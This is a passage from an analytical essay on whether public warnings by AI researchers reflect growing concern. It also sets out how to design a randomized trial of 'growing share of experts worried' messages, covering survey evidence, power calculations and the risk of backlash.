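A wave of warnings may also mean that researchers have become more willing to admit a worry they already had. Suppose 40% of researchers are worried and a quarter of those say so in public, so the public hears from 10% of the field. If speaking out becomes safer and half of the worried researchers do it, the public hears from 20%, even though no more researchers are worried than before.

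Coxon's account supports this explanation. Coxon says many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, people were already worried before the resignation, and the statements that followed it may have made some of that worry public.

Researchers can also stay silent because they misjudge their colleagues. Michael and colleagues asked language researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and how many others they thought would agree. The predictions were often wrong, and respondents greatly underestimated, for example, how many colleagues wanted the field to learn more from neighbouring sciences. Researchers who make the same mistake about AI risk might keep quiet for fear of seeming odd, and a public statement would show them that others share their views. Schulman gave this kind of reason for signing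 in July, writing that the statement "helps establish common knowledge". A belief is common knowledge when people share it and also know that the others share it.

The attention a warning gets is an even poorer guide to what researchers believe. Lichtenberg compares three resignations in which people made similar points.

| Who resigned | When | Approximate views of the post |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
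| Mrinank Sharma | February 2026 | 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Judged by views, concern fell between 2024 and early 2026 and then rose a hundredfold in seven months. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had changed more than the message. By September, most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them, so people were receptive to a warning about AI companies. Another possible cause is what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true.

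Anonymous surveys are the best way to separate the concern researchers hold from the concern they voice, because researchers risk little by answering candidly. The one comparison available doesn't suggest that the two rise together. Public warnings were unusually prominent in 2023, with Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement, but the share of ESPAI respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance was lower that autumn than in 2022. Some of that fall may come from differences in who answered, but the results show no sign of a surge in concern.

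People may also voice more worry than they hold. Critics told Axios that AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful and to invite regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. This criticism applies most to executives. It applies least to Coxon, who quit two months before receiving any equity in Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Hubinger and Marks gave up less, since they kept their jobs. But announcing that a company has no plan for controlling its future products would be an odd way for its head of alignment research to promote them.

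Giving up money is good evidence that someone is sincere. It doesn't show that they have become more worried, because a person can hold the same fear for years before finding it unbearable or saving enough to leave. The seniority pattern that Marks describes may not show growing worry either. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 and presented their new company as more safety-minded. Its most senior people may be the most worried because worried people started it, rather than because their experience made them more worried.

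### When senior researchers say they have changed their minds

Among these events, the best evidence of a shift comes from people who describe what they used to think. Hinton said in 2023 that he had expected general AI to be decades away but now expected it sooner, and he put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Christiano, who had worked on AI safety for at least ten years by 2026, now saw a serious danger in the very near term.

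Some of the July signers also said they were surprised, though more by the pace of progress than by its dangers. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and still found recent progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, wrote that she was surprised "again and again", no matter how often she updated her predictions. If many researchers are like Chan, they update too slowly, and that is when a past trend can help predict a future one.

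Accounts like these avoid several of the problems with surveys. A change in one person's view can't result from surveying different people, asking a new question or getting a different response rate. Staff at AI companies also know things the public doesn't, because they see models before release. Journalists at Axios wrote that they had talked with dozens of such people over several months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned". This evidence is informal, but it describes a change in what people say privately, so a greater willingness to speak in public is less likely to explain it.

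It is therefore reasonable to conclude that some senior researchers have become more worried. It is harder to conclude that a growing share of experts are worried, because researchers who become more worried have a reason to say so publicly, sometimes by resigning, while those who become less worried mostly don't.

Public changes of mind can give a misleading picture of the trend. Suppose 8,000 of a field's 20,000 researchers are worried. Over a year, 1,000 researchers start to worry and 1,600 stop, so the worried share falls from 40% to 37%. If one in a hundred of the newly worried goes public and the newly reassured stay silent, newspapers can accurately report that ten researchers have become worried, even though the worried share fell.

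Choosing the people before looking at their views would reduce this bias. For instance, someone could list everyone who was chief scientist of a major AI company or won a leading AI prize before 2023, then record what each said about catastrophe in 2023 and what they say now. The list should include those who became calmer and those who never changed, and private interviews could reach those who avoid the press. The results would still describe only a small elite.

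## How a trend message about AI experts can be tested

No published experiment or campaign message test appears to have measured the effect of telling people that a growing share of AI experts are worried about AI. The nearest studies tested alarming headlines, campaign slogans, claims of scientific agreement and a public lecture, all about AI. They give some idea of how big an effect to expect, and a well-designed trial could avoid several of their weaknesses.

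### The closest existing tests

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

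The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the standard deviation was about 1.2 points, both effect sizes (d) are a little over 0.2. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, where ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this was not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

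A trend message would probably have a smaller effect, because it is a single sentence, whereas these participants read five alarming headlines in a row. The experiments also varied which dangers people read about, not what they were told about experts' views, so they can't show whether citing experts adds anything.

Campaigners have compared messages more directly. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. For jobs and children, wordings that stressed a concrete risk also did better than wordings that appealed to consensus or to what other people were doing. Those appeals were the closest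 of the wordings to a norm message.

This is discouraging for anyone planning a campaign about worried experts, but a ranking can't show whether a message changes minds. Some message will rank first even if none has any effect, and one that people call uncompelling might still make them more concerned. The result for existential risk also depends on only three wordings, which people read almost a year before the warnings of September 2026.

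*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, a 2026 article, reports two preregistered experiments that also tested claims of agreement among scientists, but about AI's benefits. The messages increased support for AI research indirectly, by raising perceived consensus, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope. The evidence for the steps after perceived consensus is correlational, as in the mediation analyses discussed earlier. The evidence that the messages raised perceived consensus is stronger, and it suggests that people revise their view of what scientists think about AI when told.

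*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports the largest changes but has the weakest design. It compares answers before and after an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction, then discussed objections with a moderator and took questions. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 gave the same answer.

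| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | 12 points up |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | 10 points up |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | 3 points up |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | 4 points down |

The event had no control group, and its audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to the speaker, who also co-wrote the paper. People who found the talk unconvincing may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. The pattern in the table is also less reliable than it looks, because the survey asked about earlier familiarity only after the event, and people surprised by the talk might have remembered knowing less than they did. Still, it is plausible that newcomers' answers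 would change the most, since they had the most to learn.

### Four versions of one message

A trial needs a trend to report, preferably a real one. The share of ESPAI respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance fell between 2022 and 2023, so researchers can't honestly tell participants that it is growing. They could invent a rise and correct it afterwards, but some participants would miss or forget the correction. The best true substitute is the increase in the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. The 78% figure in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* is closer to "worried", but there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

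All participants would read the same opening sentence: "AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023." A computer would then randomly assign each participant one of four second sentences, all fifteen words long.

| Group | Second sentence |
|---|---|
| No norm | "One question was about how high a priority society should give to AI safety research." |
| Static | "In the 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted a higher priority for AI safety research." |
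| Dynamic | "Over these seven years, a growing share wanted a higher priority for AI safety research." |
| Dynamic plus level | "The share wanting a higher priority for AI safety research rose from 49% to 70%." |

The no-norm group reads about the same survey and topic as the other groups, so a difference between it and another group can't come merely from thinking about AI safety. Comparing it with the static group shows whether giving the current figure helps or hurts. Comparing the static group with the dynamic-plus-level group shows what the trend adds, since both read that the latest figure is 70%. If the dynamic group does better than the dynamic-plus-level group, people may be imagining a share higher than 70%.

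Because 70% is a majority, this version resembles the laundry signs more than the meat messages. To test a minority norm, researchers could repeat the trial with a message about the smaller share of experts who wanted safety research prioritised "much more", after checking that this share hasn't fallen since 2022.

A fifth group could read an equally short argument for AI safety research that doesn't mention expert opinion. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a similar precaution in an experiment on science funding. Some participants used an AI writing tool to imagine how funding cuts might affect them. Others read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured, and this story was also meant to encourage support for science. If participants were only trying to please the researchers, both groups should have become more supportive.

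### What to measure

Each participant would answer three kinds of question after reading the message.

- **Perceived expert opinion:** What share of AI researchers want a higher priority for safety research now, and what share will in five years?
- **Own concern:** How worried are you that AI could cause a catastrophe?
- **Policy support:** Should companies pause the development of more advanced AI, or continue?

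Readers' estimates of expert opinion also show whether the message leaves them better informed. If readers of the dynamic version guess that 90% of researchers want safety research to have a higher priority, the message has misled them even though it was accurate.

The policy question should be one that divides people. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of Americans already supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards. An effect of d = 0.1 would raise that to only about 88%, but on a closely divided question it would raise support from 48% to 52%. It would also help to give participants a small real decision, such as whether to donate part of their payment to an AI safety charity.

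After these questions, participants would say whether the text described a rise, a fall, or no change, or did not mention change. They would then say whether they think the share has really risen, because someone can remember the message without believing it. A trial that checks only memory would count that person as a success.

The main analysis should include everyone. Limiting it to people who noticed and believed the trend would spoil the comparison, because they are probably more attentive and trusting than average, and nobody can identify their counterparts in the no-norm group, which was shown no trend. If 60% of readers believed the trend and the message had no effect on the rest, an average effect of 0.07 would mean an effect of about 0.12 on believers.

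The researchers should also choose their main comparison in advance. Four groups form six pairs, so three outcomes give 18 comparisons, and about one of these would be significant by chance alone. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses and had to correct for this. The 0.31-point rise they found had a p-value of .04 before the correction and .25 after it.

A month later, participants would answer the same questions about concern and policy in what looks like an unrelated survey. This would show whether the effect lasts. It would also make participants less likely to give the answer they think the researchers want, since few would connect the survey with a sentence they read a month earlier.

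### How many people the trial needs

With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of d is about √(2/*n*). A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of getting there, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, or 2.80 in total. Setting d = 2.80 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2 × 2.80² / d² = 15.7 / d².

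The sample therefore has to be four times as large to detect an effect half the size.

| Effect to detect (d) | Where an effect of this size appeared | People per group | Four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | Original online meat experiments | 100 | 400 |
| 0.20 | Five headlines about existential risk; top of the range for trend messages about the environment | 390 | 1,600 |
| 0.12 | Scientific consensus messages, on belief | 1,100 | 4,400 |
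| 0.07 | Pooled trend messages about vegetarian meals | 3,200 | 12,800 |
| 0.05 | Climate consensus messages, on worry | 6,300 | 25,000 |

A sensible target is to detect an effect of d = 0.07, since past trials of trend messages mostly found small effects. Doing so would take about 12,800 people, more than all three of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments combined. If the trial found no difference at all, the margin of error would be about ±0.05, which would rule out most effects a campaigner would care about.

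A smaller trial would be cheaper but could easily mislead. With 390 people per group and a true effect of 0.07, researchers would have only about a one in six chance of a significant result. To be significant, the estimate would have to be at least 0.14, twice the true effect. If publication bias kept nonsignificant results out of print, the message would look at least twice as effective as it is.

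Researchers need fewer people if they ask about concern a few days before the message as well as after it. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier one removes about half of the variation between people, and about 1,630 people per group are enough instead of 3,200. Testing two main comparisons instead of one, each at the 2.5% level, raises the 3,200 to about 3,900. If one in six people don't return for the follow-up, as in the British meat experiment, the trial has to start with about 3,840 per group to end with 3,200.

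### An audience that has already heard the warnings

If this trial were run in late 2026, participants would have recently heard a lot about worried AI experts. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was front-page news in September, and the heads of several AI companies then called for a slowdown.

Polls from the following weeks found widespread concern. In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults on 13–15 September, nearly two thirds saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). A Quinnipiac poll published on 30 September found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that only 8% thought AI was moving too slowly.

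It is less clear how much of this concern was new. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from about three months before the resignation. Of those voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, though only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. The difference between 27% and nearly two thirds does not establish a trend, because people can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid rise in concern, but in Quinnipiac's polls the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March.

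Random assignment keeps the comparison fair by giving each group about the same number of people who followed the news, but their earlier exposure probably makes the effect smaller. Suppose the message has an effect of 0.14 on people who didn't know about the trend and none on people who did. If half of the audience already knew, the average effect would be 0.07, and the trial would need 3,200 people per group instead of 800. People in the no-norm group would also remember the headlines, so the trial would measure the effect of one more reminder.

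The message could even reassure people who, after a month of warnings, assume that nearly every AI researcher is alarmed. To test this, researchers need to ask participants what share of AI experts they think are worried before showing them the message. They can then check whether the message raises concern among those who guessed too low and lowers it among those who guessed too high.

Researchers should decide how to divide participants into groups before seeing the results. *The As-If Machine*, for example, predicted that its writing tool would have a larger effect on people who were less familiar with the topic, and specified beforehand which answers on a 7-point scale would count as low familiarity. Such tests need large samples, though. Detecting a difference of 0.07 between the effects on two halves of the audience takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of 0.07.

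All four groups also have to take part at the same time. If the static group had answered in August 2026 and the dynamic group in late September, the news could have produced a difference that looked like the effect of a trend. Repeating the trial in a quieter year, or in a country where the warnings got less coverage, would show how much the result depends on the news at the time.

### Suspicion that alarm is marketing

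In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans said AI leaders warn of human extinction to make their products seem more powerful or important. About half thought the warnings were sincere. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, calls the sceptics "a loud minority", but a quarter of the audience is enough to weaken a message that would not have had a large effect anyway. People can also believe a warning is sincere without trusting the judgement of the person who gives it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

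Those polls asked about company leaders, whereas ESPAI surveys people who publish research. Readers may not make that distinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* also reports that Americans view AI, as a field of research, less favourably than the other two. Messages about AI researchers may therefore work less well than results from climate messages suggest.

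To test whether suspicion weakens the trend message, a trial could show half of each group an extra sentence, such as "The researchers were chosen because they had published papers, not because of where they worked." If suspicion does weaken the message, this sentence should make the trend more persuasive but have little effect on the no-norm group.

A more ambitious test would compare sources directly. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which 635 Chinese adults read a mock social media post about an AI risk from one of six sources, including scientists, AI companies and the government. Participants rated their trust in science before and after reading the post. With about 106 people per source, this design can reliably detect a difference between two sources only if it is about 0.38 standard deviations or more. A trial of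 a trend message should use the same before-and-after questions about trust but include far more people.

Researchers can find out why people reject a message by asking them to explain in their own words. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorted people's reasons for disagreeing with the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In 23.4% of the answers, people rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and in 8.8% they said that AI would be under human control. Others said that AI was not yet a threat or that other problems were more important. For a trend message, useful categories might include "they want publicity", "it's a fashion" and "the survey is biased". Those sorting the answers should not know which message each participant read, because they may see suspicion where they expect it.

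An average effect can hide people who disbelieve the message and don't respond to it, or people in whom it backfires. Suppose the message lowers concern by 0.20 standard deviations among the 26% who see AI warnings as marketing and raises it by 0.15 among everyone else. The average effect would be 0.74 × 0.15 − 0.26 × 0.20 = 0.06 standard deviations, which would look like a small success.

To detect a backlash among people who suspect marketing, researchers should ask about that suspicion several days before showing the message, since the message itself could cause it. In a trial with 3,200 people per group, about 830 in each would be suspicious, enough to detect a backlash of d = 0.14 or more among them. Researchers should compare suspicious people who read the message with suspicious people in the no-norm group, because comparing them with trusting readers would mostly show that suspicious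 people worry less to begin with.

### If the next survey shows no rise

The phrase "a growing share of AI researchers" becomes misleading as soon as the share stops growing, while a static message about a 2023 survey remains true whatever later surveys find. The growth could easily stop, since support for more safety research barely rose between 2022 and 2023.

A survey can show a fall even when the true share has risen. If the true share goes from 70% to 72% and about 1,300 people answer each survey, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the second survey has roughly a one in eight chance of showing a lower figure than the first. If opinion has levelled off at 70%, the chance is about one in two. A campaign that relies on the trend would then have to explain an apparent fall in its own source.

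The campaign's opponents would also have their own trend message, "Fewer AI researchers now want more safety work." If people expect a rise to continue, as Barnfield's participants did with political parties, they may also expect a fall to continue. The opponents' message could then reassure people as much as the original message worried them, and it would have the advantage of being newer.

How much a reversal reduces trust is unknown, but researchers could measure this at the end of the same trial without deceiving anyone. The share of ESPAI respondents who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance has already fallen, which is a disappointing result for campaigners. At the follow-up, half of each group would read about this fall and the other half would read something unrelated. Everyone would then rate their own concern about AI and their trust in AI researchers, surveys of those researchers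 and the people who publicise the results.

If the fall reduces trust by about the same amount in every group, the trend message carries no special risk. If it reduces trust more among people who had read about a growing share, the extra loss is a harm caused by the trend wording, which a campaigner could weigh against the benefit. For example, suppose the trend wording raises concern by 0.05 more than the static wording, but a reversal has a 50% chance of happening and would lower concern by an extra 0.12 among people who had read the trend. The expected loss is 0.06, which is larger than the 0.05 gain, so the static message would be the better choice.

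The dynamic-plus-level message may be the safest way to mention a trend. Saying that the share "rose from 49% to 70%", with the survey years, describes a past period, so no later survey can make it false. Readers may still take it as a forecast, but their answers to the question about researchers' views in five years would show whether they do.
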